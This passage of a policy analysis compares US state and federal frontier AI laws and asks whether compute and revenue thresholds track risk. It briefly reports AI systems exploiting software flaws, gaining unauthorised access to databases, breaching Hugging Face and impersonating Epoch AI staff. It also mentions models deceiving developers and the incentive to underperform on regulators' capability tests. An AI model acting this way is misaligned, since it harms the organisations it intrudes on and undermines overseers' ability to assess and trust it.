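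SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, is further evidence against treating the threshold as the main problem. It uses the same 10^26 figure and reserves most of its duties for companies with high revenue. It addresses small models in a legislative finding, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models from smaller companies "may pose significant catastrophic risk" in the future and may then need another law. The bigger change was in the duties, as SB 53 has no ban on releasing a dangerous model, no shutdown requirement and no rules for cloud companies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw the same shift from liability towards transparency in that year's bills in New York and Michigan.

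### What changed in SB 53 before it passed

SB 53 also lost a good deal on its way through the legislature. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) listed thirteen changes that the bill's author had accepted to answer its opponents. The main ones were these:

- The bill no longer required independent audits, which would have started in 2030.
- The revenue threshold for a large frontier developer rose from $100 million to $500 million.
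- Models below the compute threshold dropped out of the bill.
- The Attorney General lost the power to adjust the definition of a covered developer, and the Department of Technology gained only the power to recommend changes.
- Companies below the revenue threshold got a much shorter transparency report.
- Companies could send their assessments of risks from internal use to the state confidentially instead of publishing them.
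- Most kinds of safety incident became reportable only if somebody was actually harmed.

Only two or three of the thirteen changes were aimed at smaller companies. Raising the revenue threshold helped a developer with $300 million in sales, but not Google. Dropping the audits, allowing confidential filings, narrowing the incident reports and lowering the maximum penalty helped every company above the threshold, including Google and OpenAI. The public argument for narrowing the bill was largely about startups, but most of the relief went to companies too large to be exempted by any revenue threshold under discussion.

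One change went the other way. The bill once defined a catastrophe as death or serious injury to more than 100 people, according to an earlier California Assembly analysis, and the final law lowered the figure to 50.

CCIA still objected to the revenue test, in a joint letter with the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another technology trade group. They wanted the bill to focus on "model risk, not developer size", and cited DeepSeek. The principle is reasonable, but DeepSeek is a poor example. Its best-known models took far fewer operations to train than the bill's threshold of 10^26, so the law would not have covered them even without the revenue test. Only a lower compute threshold or a test of what models can do would have covered them, and either would also have covered many more of the small firms that the groups wanted to protect from "significant costs".

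### Two companies on either side of $500 million

Suppose two companies each train a model with 1.5 × 10^26 operations and release it in March 2027. At $2 per chip-hour, each has spent about $210 million on computing. One had revenue of $490 million in 2026, and the other had $510 million.

| Duty under SB 53 | $490 million | $510 million |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a transparency report with basic facts about the model | Yes | Yes |
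| Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | Yes | Yes |
| Make no false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Protect safety staff who report dangers | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it and review it every year | No | Yes |
| Summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators in each transparency report | No | Yes |
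| Send the state regular summaries of risks from using its models internally, normally every three months | No | Yes |
| Run an anonymous channel for staff concerns and give monthly updates to those who use it | No | Yes |
| Face civil penalties for breaking the disclosure, reporting and framework rules | No | Yes |

The basic transparency report has seven items: the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on using it. A developer could fit all of this on one web page. The $490 million company doesn't have to assess whether its model could help someone make a weapon, or to publish the results if it does.

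SB 53's penalty section applies only to large frontier developers, which is a larger difference than the table suggests. The Act sets no fine if a smaller frontier developer fails to publish a transparency report or hides a critical incident. The developer's staff can still sue if it retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

Judged by the compute threshold, the two companies' models are equally capable, so the revenue threshold separates the companies by size alone. Revenue isn't a very good measure of what they can afford either. A company that has just spent $210 million on one training run can pay a few people to write a safety framework, whether its sales were $490 million or $510 million. The revenue threshold does protect much smaller firms, such as a company with $30 million in sales and one very expensive model.

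The test uses the previous calendar year's revenue, which favours fast-growing companies. If the smaller company's revenue rises to $2 billion during 2027, it keeps the lighter duties until 1 January 2028. It would cross the threshold sooner if a company with $20 million in sales acquired it.

A laboratory with no product has even fewer duties. The transparency report is due only when a developer makes a model available to others, and letting an outside group test the model doesn't count. A company that raised billions from investors, trained a model with 10^27 operations and used it only internally would have to report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements and protect its safety staff. Its risks would come from internal use, but because it would have no revenue, it would not have to send the state summaries of those risks.

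Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* mentions a concern that companies might stay just below one of the thresholds. This seems unlikely at the revenue threshold, because a company would have to give up sales to avoid writing documents, and the leading developers passed $500 million some time ago. It is a little more plausible at the compute threshold, since a developer planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 operations could cut it by 5% with little loss in the model's ability. However, the basic duties it would avoid are very light.

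### Which companies SB 53 covers

Brookings estimates that the law covers five to eight companies, and names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The same article states that no existing model passes the threshold of 10^26 operations, which it puts several orders of magnitude above current training runs. The two statements can't both be right, because a company with more than $500 million in revenue is a large frontier developer only if it has trained a model above the threshold or begun to.

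The statement about existing models is the mistaken one. xAI's Grok 3 passed 10^26 training operations seven months before Newsom signed SB 53, and according to Sacks's figure, the leading models now use about ten times that many.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are therefore clearly covered. So is xAI, which Brookings leaves out. Because Elon Musk also controls SpaceX, the affiliate rule means xAI would pass the revenue test even if it sold nothing itself. Meta is almost certainly covered too, since its largest 2024 model was already within a factor of three of the training-compute threshold and training runs have grown quickly since. Microsoft's status is less certain because it long relied on OpenAI's models. Its own revenue matters only if it has begun training a model of this size, and a minority stake in OpenAI makes the two companies affiliates only if it gives Microsoft control.

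Five to eight companies is still a reasonable estimate, but outsiders cannot check it. SB 53 does not require a company to declare that it is a frontier developer or to publish how many operations it used. A developer that wrongly concluded it was below 10^26 would publish nothing, and outsiders could not distinguish it from a company with no duties.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The legislature modelled the act's thresholds on SB 1047. Governor Hochul signed the act that December on condition that legislators rewrite it. In a memorandum quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected that the act would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She signed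 the rewritten version on 27 March 2026.

| | As passed, June 2025 | As amended, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 operations costing over $100 million, or a model distilled from one of these for more than $5 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Companies with the full duties | Those that have spent over $100 million in total on computing for covered models | Those with over $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates |
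| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No ban |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours |
| Start | 90 days after becoming law | 1 January 2027 |

The Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025) sets out the original definitions, and Willkie (2025), a law firm, describes the release ban. Replacing the spending threshold with a revenue threshold reduced the duties of one kind of company, the laboratory that spends heavily on computing and sells little. A startup that had spent $150 million of investors' money on a 10^26-operation model would have had every duty under the original text, but now it has to file only the short report and the incident reports. The change made no difference to OpenAI or Google, which exceed both thresholds. Dropping the release ban, by contrast, relieved every developer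 the law covers.

The distillation clause was the only attempt in any of these state laws to cover small models made from large ones, but it would have done less than it appears to. A startup that spent $6 million distilling a strong small model would have made a "frontier model", but it would have had no duties until it had spent $100 million on such models in total and become a "large developer". The clause would mostly have covered the small models that large laboratories distil from their own big ones. Those models can be very capable, as Ball and Ramakrishnan's example of o1-mini suggests, and under the amended law a large developer can release one trained with fewer than 10^26 operations without a transparency report. Losing the clause therefore mainly weakened the rules for large developers, while critics of the exemptions are concerned about small firms.

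The amended law still goes further than California's in several ways. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large frontier developer to describe its framework "in detail" and to file a statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it. The office can add reporting requirements by regulation. It will also publish the names of the companies that have filed, which should be the first official list of large frontier developers.

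Large developers pay for the office in "pro rata shares", but the law does not specify what the shares are proportional to. If the office cost $10 million a year and six companies split the bill equally, each would pay about $1.7 million. That is about 0.3% of revenue for a company that has just passed $500 million, and about 0.0005% of Alphabet's 2024 revenue. If shares were based on revenue, each company would pay the same percentage, and the office could adopt that method in its rules.

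### What Illinois added

Illinois's SB 315 uses California's thresholds and, like New York, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, or 24 hours if the incident puts people in imminent danger (Developments Today's *Illinois is moving to set a state baseline for frontier model oversight*). Its main addition is the independent audit, a provision that advocates had sought in California and New York without success (MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*).

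SB 1047 would have required audits from 2026. SB 53 would have required them from 2030, but legislators removed that provision. The argument for restoring it is that companies otherwise judge their own compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation points out in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to find out whether a large developer follows its own framework, so the state must rely on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom's verdict that the bill "does a little, not enough".

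The cost of an audit is largely fixed, so among companies above the threshold it will burden the smallest most. But no company above the threshold is a startup in the usual sense, and the $490 million company in the example would not need an audit.

The audits may matter outside Illinois too. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard wherever their models are available. That seems likely for audits, because a company uses the same framework and safety staff everywhere, and an audit done for Illinois would check both. Californians could therefore benefit from a safeguard that their legislature removed. Companies have less reason to extend the 72-hour deadline to California, where they can still take 15 days, though they will have to gather the facts just as quickly for Illinois.

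According to MultiState, OpenAI supports this convergence and calls it "reverse federalism", meaning that matching state laws add up to a national standard. CSIS lists similar bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. But each state took the 10^26 and $500 million figures from California, so three legislatures would have to act to correct an error in either one.

### The yearly review and the first year

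The California Department of Technology accepted public comments until 1 June 2026 for its first annual review of the definitions. It must apply a different standard from the one in SB 1047, and that difference could determine whether the threshold rises or falls.

SB 1047 directed its agency to keep the threshold on models that "pose significant risk" of critical harm. SB 53 calls for a definition of "frontier model" that fits models at the frontier of AI development, and a definition of "large frontier developer" that fits well-resourced frontier developers. Leading models now take about 10^27 operations to train, so a department that followed SB 53's text closely would have reason to raise the threshold, while one that followed SB 1047's standard might have to lower it as algorithms improve. The Assembly committee's analysis leaves some room for the second approach, noting that the compute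 needed for a model capable of catastrophe may fall and that the department may recommend criteria based on what models can do.

The law's first year in force has produced little public evidence. California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and the Attorney General, who receives whistleblower reports, do not have to publish their first summaries until 1 January 2027. The summaries will be anonymous and combine all the companies. Because there are only five to eight large developers, officials may have to leave out much of the detail to keep a company from being recognised.

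The most detailed study of the law so far is *Trust but Verify* by Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026), which the Carnegie Endowment published in November. Two of its co-authors have close ties to the law. Cuéllar, now at Anthropic, helped lead the report that shaped SB 53, and Chen has since joined the Office of Emergency Services. The study defends the law as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows which stricter rules would work. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point. But Singer and colleagues also think California must make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and they leave open which companies the law should cover.

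Their concern about incidents is well founded. They note that over the past year models have exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. SB 53 would not require developers to report most such cases. A break-in by a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it kills or injures someone, causes catastrophic harm, or involves the model deceiving its developer in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Even the theft of a frontier model counts only if someone is killed or injured. The September 2025 amendments narrowed the definition to actual harm, so the largest developers can comply fully without reporting the most informative incidents, and the state learns about those from the news.

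## Does training compute track risk?

A training compute threshold can identify models that might cause a catastrophe only if more training compute makes a model more capable and more capable models are more dangerous. Both claims hold up fairly well for models that the leading companies release at about the same time, but less well when a law applies the same threshold to models from different years.

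### From compute to ability

*Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) traces compute thresholds to the "scaling laws". A large model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and these laws describe how its prediction error falls steadily as developers add compute and data in the right proportions. Companies can therefore forecast roughly how well a model will predict before they train it. Lower error usually means better results on practical tasks such as programming, though some abilities still appear without warning.

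The errors in Epoch AI's estimates of training compute show roughly how closely compute tracks benchmark performance. Companies often do not publish their training compute, so Epoch AI, which keeps a large public database of training runs, sometimes estimates it from a model's benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. For DeepSeek-V2, a Chinese model, the estimate was 4.6 × 10^24 operations, but the real figure was 1.0 × 10^24. Compute can therefore reliably distinguish a 10^24 model from a more capable 10^26 one, but a model at 8 × 10^25 may easily be better than one at 1.2 × 10^26.

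Compute also largely determines which companies lead. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute probably can't make up the whole difference through better research. It can copy the leaders' techniques, but they can copy its own, and testing new ideas also takes a lot of compute.

In early 2025 Caputo thought this period might be ending, partly because developers were running out of good text to train on. But training runs have kept growing. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. Companies would be unlikely to spend that much if they thought scaling up had stopped working.

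### The same ability for less compute

Developers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from fewer operations. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every nine months, it grows about 2.5-fold a year, but published estimates range from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold, according to Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025).

Chinese developers have a particularly strong reason to economise, because American export controls keep them from buying the most advanced chips. Yutong Zhang, president of Moonshot AI, said that this "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", Fortune (2026) reported. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* attributes the model's roughly 2.5-fold gain in efficiency over Kimi K2 to changes in its design and training. DeepSeek's R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate,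 compared with a rough guess of 4 × 10^25 for o1. That estimate puts R1 below both the American and European thresholds.

Distillation saves compute too. DeepSeek used R1 to teach several smaller models, and Epoch AI compared their results on two tests.

| Model | Size (active parameters) | Competition mathematics (MATH) | Graduate-level science (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 71.5% |
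| Distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's skill at mathematics but did only a little better than guessing on the four-option science questions. Epoch AI concludes that distillation can probably cut the compute needed for broad ability several times over, though not tenfold, and that the savings can be much larger for a narrow skill. This is a problem for compute thresholds, because some of the abilities that worry legislators, such as breaking into computers, are fairly narrow.

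Models can also gain ability after training, which the thresholds do not count. According to *Beyond Training*, a model may do better if it reasons for longer, tries a problem many times, or works with tools and a memory of earlier steps. Caputo's main concern is that once a model's ability depends on how much computing its users give it, a regulator who knows only the training compute can no longer predict what the model will be able to do.

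Extra reasoning costs money for every question, which ought to limit casual misuse, though that limit does not last long. Epoch AI finds that the price of running a model at a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level.

### How many models exceed the thresholds

The largest training run of 2023, for Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 operations. That was half the American threshold and five times the EU's, so both thresholds were close to the size of the largest training runs when officials chose them.

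By mid-2025, Epoch AI had placed 33 models above 10^25 and found another 22 that it could not confidently place below. It searched recent releases from companies with enough chips to train such a model, the leading scores on public benchmarks, and the most downloaded open models. Where it could, it calculated compute from the size of the model and its training data, or from the number of chips and the length of training. Otherwise it estimated compute from the model's performance.

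The list includes companies that few people would call AI giants, such as the Saudi oil company Aramco and the startup Inflection. Three of the 33 models are video generators.

Epoch AI rates only nine of its 33 estimates as high-precision, and none of the nine is for a model from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. It put the training compute of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 between 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26, so outsiders could not tell whether the model had passed the American threshold. The developer knows, but outsiders have little evidence for checking its answer.

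Two forecasts from spring 2025 estimate how quickly the number of models will grow. Epoch AI projected each year's largest training run from chip spending, chip prices and training time. It then assumed that other models would be spread below the largest much as they have been since 2010. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, started from the total compute available for AI and estimated the share that would go to training. They then divided that share among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023.

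| Forecast | Date | Models above 10^25 | Models above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 2026 | | 10 |
| Epoch AI | 2027 | | 30 (10 to 80) |
| Epoch AI | 2028 | | 80 |
| Epoch AI | 2030 | | 235 (61 to 528) |
| Kumar and Manning | End of 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) |

The forecasts differ by only about a year on when the number of models trained with more than 10^26 operations will reach 80, but they share much of their data, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks. Epoch AI's forecast for 2027 comes due within weeks, but it will be hard to check because developers have published fewer details of their training in recent years.

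The 235 models would belong to far fewer companies. The forecasts also cover only notable models, such as those with many citations, many users or a high cost. This excludes few models near the frontier but many that used less training compute. In 2025 Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models above 10^23 operations, the EU's guide figure for a general-purpose model, and considered fewer than half of them notable.

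In Epoch AI's median scenario, developers release only about 11 models in 2030 trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest. By then the average notable model takes about 10^26 operations to train, so a threshold set at that level, which began above every existing model, would cover much of the industry.

### From ability to danger

Tests of cyberattack ability provide the best evidence on whether the leading models are also the most dangerous. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares open models with closed ones, which people can use only through the developer. The institute gave the models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and had them attack simulated company networks on their own. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human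 expert about 20 hours.

AISI's test results fit what supporters of thresholds would predict. The most capable models it has tested have always been closed ones from the leading developers. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen since it began testing.

But the others are not far behind. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. On the long attacks, it matched a model almost seven months older. In 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Governments therefore seem to have closer to half a year to prepare for cyberattacks than the roughly two years that better algorithms alone would suggest.

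The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 at cyberattack, though it judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models. Later tests put the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, combined. That advantage gave Anthropic a lead of only several months in this one dangerous ability. If the leaders' largest training runs now take about 10^27 operations, which is Sacks's figure, a company using a tenth of that would be right at the American threshold, and small differences in counting could decide whether the law covered it.

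A model's general ability is also an imperfect guide to its skill at cyberattacks. Moonshot says Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, is the largest open model yet. But The Decoder reports that it remains well behind the leading American models at building exploits, which are programs that take advantage of software flaws. According to The Decoder, this weakness may support an American official's accusation that Moonshot distilled one of Anthropic's models. A distilled model may do well on the skills in its training examples and poorly on others.

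Models that trail the best ones can still do real damage. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, described a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at a cost of about $1,000 each. It worked from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. An attacker needs only a model that can build an exploit before people update their browsers, even if better models exist.

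The danger also depends on who can get a model and what safeguards it has. The developer of a closed model can watch for misuse, ban users and withdraw the model, but nobody can do this with an open model once people have copies. Open models are also cheaper to run. AISI paid about $85 for one long simulated attack with Opus 4.6 and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Suppose two developers each use 2 × 10^26 operations to train equally capable models, and one publishes its model while the other offers its model only through a monitored service. The first has created a greater risk of misuse, but both fall on the same side of the threshold.

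### Biology and the incidents of 2026

The evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards block fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of the American models it was compared with, but this doesn't show how useful the answers would be to someone making a weapon. AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from its cyber tests.

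Epoch AI searched for specialised biology models trained with more than 10^25 operations and found none. If an existing biology model turned out to be dangerous, neither the European presumption nor the American threshold would identify it. This supports Newsom's objection to SB 1047.

The incidents that drew attention in 2026, including those behind the European Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly involved the largest developers. OpenAI breached Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face used an open model, GLM-5.2, in its defence, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*.

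These cases are good evidence that the leading companies need watching, but weaker evidence about everyone else. Large developers run more tests, have more users and face more scrutiny, so people are more likely to notice when their models do harm. When a criminal uses a downloaded model on a private computer, no company can see or report it.

A model's developer may also have no part in the harm. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* mentions three events in October 2026 involving the company Trajectory Labs, in which AI agents probed Epoch AI's website and impersonated its staff. The agents did not reach any private data. The frontier laws place no duties on a company that runs agents on someone else's model, whatever its agents do.

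### A fixed threshold over four years

A simple example shows how these trends affect a threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose legislators set it when the largest training run is exactly that size, because they are worried about what that model can do. Assume that the largest run then grows five times a year, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for any given ability to a third each year (about the middle of the published range), and that a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing each year, the recent rate in Epoch AI's data. At $2 per chip-hour, the original run costs about $140 million.

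| Years later | Largest run | Cost of a run at the 10^26 threshold | Compute needed to match the original model | Cost of matching it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | $140 million | 10^26 | $140 million |
| 1 | 5 × 10^26 | $94 million | 3.3 × 10^25 | $31 million |
| 2 | 2.5 × 10^27 | $63 million | 1.1 × 10^25 | $7 million |
| 3 | 1.25 × 10^28 | $42 million | 3.7 × 10^24 | $1.6 million |
| 4 | 6.25 × 10^28 | $28 million | 1.2 × 10^24 | $350,000 |

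After three years the threshold is too narrow, because a company can spend $1.6 million to match the model that worried legislators and the law does not cover it.

Whether the threshold is also too broad is less clear. Because algorithms have improved, a model trained with 10^26 operations today is more capable than an earlier model trained with the same compute. If the earlier model was dangerous, the new one is too, and the law is right to cover it, even though it uses less than a hundredth of the compute of the leading model and many startups can raise enough money to train it.

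The threshold becomes too broad only where people have learned to defend against older abilities. At the assumed rates, a model trained with 10^26 operations in the third year is about as capable as the leading model was 1.8 years earlier. Suppose that software companies need one year to fix the kinds of flaws a new model can find, while governments need five years to prepare for a new biological threat. The threshold is then too broad for cyberattacks, because it covers some models that are between one and 1.8 years behind and can no longer do much harm. In the same year, it misses models more than 1.8 years behind that could still help someone make a biological weapon, so it is too narrow for that danger.

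These numbers depend on the assumptions, especially the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. But the threshold would fail in both ways at every rate within the published range, as long as some defences take much longer to build than others.

### Alternatives to a fixed threshold

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) compares setting a compute threshold above, at or below the frontier. A threshold above the frontier would cover only future models, whose abilities nobody can predict well. One at the frontier may come too late, because existing models may already be dangerous. One below it is the most cautious, but may burden developers unnecessarily. The paper put 10^26 above the frontier in March 2025. Less than two years later, that figure is well below the frontier, so the threshold the American states chose has become more cautious without anyone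 deciding to change it.

One alternative is to define the threshold relative to the largest training run. Kumar and Manning estimate that a rule covering every model within a factor of ten of the largest run would catch a steady 14 to 16 models a year through 2028, with a plausible range of 6 to 35. This keeps the number of regulated models manageable. But developers usually keep their compute figures secret, so a regulator would have to collect them and publish the resulting threshold for developers to know whether the rule covers their models.

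A rule of this kind would also let one company change everyone else's duties. xAI's Grok 3 took about 4.6 × 10^26 operations by Epoch AI's estimate, far more than any earlier model. The rule would have raised the threshold to a tenth of that, 4.6 × 10^25, which is above Epoch AI's estimates for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and its rough guess for o1, then among the most capable models. Epoch AI suspects that Grok 3 was inefficient for its size, so a wasteful training run could have exempted better models from regulation.

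Legislators could instead write a rising threshold into the law, such as one that grows fivefold a year. Developers would know the threshold years in advance and would not need anyone else's data. But the growth forecast could be wrong. If the threshold started at the size of the largest run and the largest run grew only threefold a year, the threshold would be more than four times too high after three years and would cover no models. Starting at a tenth of the largest run would delay this by about four and a half years. Even an accurate forecast would only keep the law focused on the leading developers, and the $1.6 million copy in the example would be further below the threshold than before.

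A threshold meant to track a fixed level of danger would have to fall as algorithms improve, and nobody knows how fast. At the lowest published rate of improvement, 1.8 times a year, a 10^26 threshold should fall to 1.7 × 10^25 after three years. At the highest rate, 5.3 times a year, it should fall to 6.7 × 10^23, about 25 times lower than at the slowest rate. With a threshold near 6.7 × 10^23, the law would cover hundreds of models, including many from universities and small companies, and most of them would probably be harmless.

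Testing what models can do avoids many of these problems, because the results don't depend on how the developer obtained an ability or how much it spent. Maldonado wants CAISI to write a legal definition based on dangerous capabilities. CAISI already runs capability tests. For example, it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and found the model about eight months behind the frontier overall.

Running the tests is cheap. At $85 a run, AISI's ten attempts at its 32-step attack would cost about $850 for a model such as Opus 4.6. Finding experts to write the tasks, and to write new ones as models improve, is expensive. So is doing the same for biology, where realistic tests are harder to build safely. AISI also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adjust its methods to get the best performance from each one.

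Developers may also train their models to do well on known tests. According to *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, open models trail closed ones by four to six months on tests whose questions are public, and by eight to ten months on private ones. Part of that difference is probably due to training on the public questions or similar ones. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation would instead have an incentive to do badly. Regulators would therefore have to keep the tests secret and check that developers had made a genuine effort, which takes time and skilled staff.

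Testing every model this thoroughly would be too expensive, so a regulator would still need a first filter. A low compute threshold could be that filter, but the open models that came closest to the leaders in cyberattack capability would also have stood out by their public benchmark scores and download counts, which a regulator could check at almost no cost.

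## Do revenue, spending and market value track power?

Capability tests could show which models are dangerous, but legislators also worry about the power of the companies that build them. Power here means being able to pay for the next leading model, reach a large public with it, and afford a long fight with a regulator. American state laws measure this with revenue, the federal FRONTIER Act would add spending on AI, and Europe's competition law for large platforms uses market value. All three measures easily identify Google as powerful, but they give different results for laboratories with plenty of investors' money and few customers, and for rich companies for which AI is a sideline.

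### Revenue

Revenue is good evidence that a company has an established position, and Andreessen Horowitz favours it as a measure because a company with sales can pay for lawyers. But it misses a laboratory that uses investors' money to train frontier models before it has many customers.

Revenue can also overstate the importance in AI of a company that earns its money elsewhere. If the oil company Aramco trained a model above 10^26 operations, its oil sales would make it a large frontier developer under the state laws. Whether that is a mistake depends on the purpose of the law. Aramco has little influence over AI today, but it could outspend nearly every AI startup next year, and it could pay someone to write a safety framework.

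The state laws make no further distinction by revenue above $500 million, so a company that has just reached the threshold has the same duties as one with Alphabet's 2024 revenue of $350 billion. A training run that costs $140 million would be 28% of a year's revenue for the smaller company and 0.04% for the larger one.

Revenue also depends on what a company chooses to charge. A developer that gives its models away can have a lot of influence with almost no sales.

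### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would combine revenue with spending. The U.S. House bill would sort developers into three tiers, and each tier would also have the duties of the ones below it.

| Tier | Who is in it | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report when releasing a new or substantially changed model; report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
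| Large frontier developer | Also had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Publish and follow a safety framework that meets federal minimum requirements; hire an independent auditor every year; send summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; register, name major owners and pay a fee |
| Very large frontier developer | Also had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the past 36 months | Hire a federally licensed verification organisation that reports at least every six months; respond to its recommendations within 14 days |

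In the upper two tiers, an outside auditor checks whether a large developer followed its own framework, and an outside verifier judges whether a very large developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. Under the bill, they are good enough if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

The lowest tier is stricter than the one in California's SB 53. Any frontier developer that breaks the reporting rules could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately, while SB 53 sets no fine for companies below its revenue threshold. Developers would also have to report the theft of a model even if nobody was hurt. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend it, whatever the company's size.

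Each dollar figure covers three years, so the annual amounts are smaller. The $50 million figure averages less than $17 million a year, and the $1 billion figure averages about $333 million. The top tier's figures average about $1.7 billion a year in revenue and $3.3 billion a year in spending.

The federal bill's 36-month window moves forward every month, while California looks only at the previous calendar year. The bill would therefore move a fast-growing company into a higher tier within weeks, if the company had also spent enough. Once the law was fully in effect, the company would then have 90 days to publish its framework.

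Suppose two companies have each trained one model above 10^26 operations. The first has revenue of $30 million a year and spends $400 million a year on AI. Over three years, its revenue is $90 million and its AI spending is $1.2 billion, so it would count as large under the federal bill but not in California. The second has revenue of $600 million a year, mostly from ordinary software, and spends $200 million a year on AI. It would count as large in California, but its three-year AI spending of $600 million would leave it in the lowest federal tier. The federal bill gives the heavier duties to the company that spends more on AI, which seems the better choice for a law about frontier models.

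California might eventually adopt a similar test, because its Department of Technology must align its recommended definitions with federal ones as far as they fit the purposes of SB 53. That requirement would matter only if Congress adopted the definitions without blocking the state law, as the FRONTIER Act would do.

### How to count spending

Spending is harder to count than revenue. A company that buys $3 billion of chips and expects to use them for six years normally spreads the cost over that period, so its accounts show $500 million a year, or $1.5 billion over the 36-month window. The bill instead counts costs that a company has paid or incurred, however its accounts treat them. If the company uses the chips only to develop AI, the full $3 billion counts.

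But companies also use the same chips to answer customers' questions, and the bill counts only spending "attributable to" development, training, security and evaluation. It does not explain how to divide shared costs. If the company attributes 30% of its $3 billion to development, it has spent $900 million and stays in the lowest tier. If it attributes 40%, it has spent $1.2 billion and could be a large developer. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes the official's power to write regulations as narrow, and the bill does not list this question among the subjects for regulation. The ambiguity matters only for companies near a threshold. Google would be far above $10 billion under any reasonable method.

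A laboratory that reached the frontier by spending $300 million a year would also stay in the lowest tier, because it would have spent only $900 million in 36 months.

The bill's definition of an affiliate may contain a drafting mistake. It covers companies that control one another "through an intermediary", which, read literally, excludes a parent that owns its AI laboratory directly. A court would probably not read it that way, but Congress could remove the doubt by adding "directly or" before that phrase.

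### Laboratories without customers

Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but objects that the top tier requires both revenue and spending. A research venture could spend well over $10 billion before selling anything and never enter that tier.

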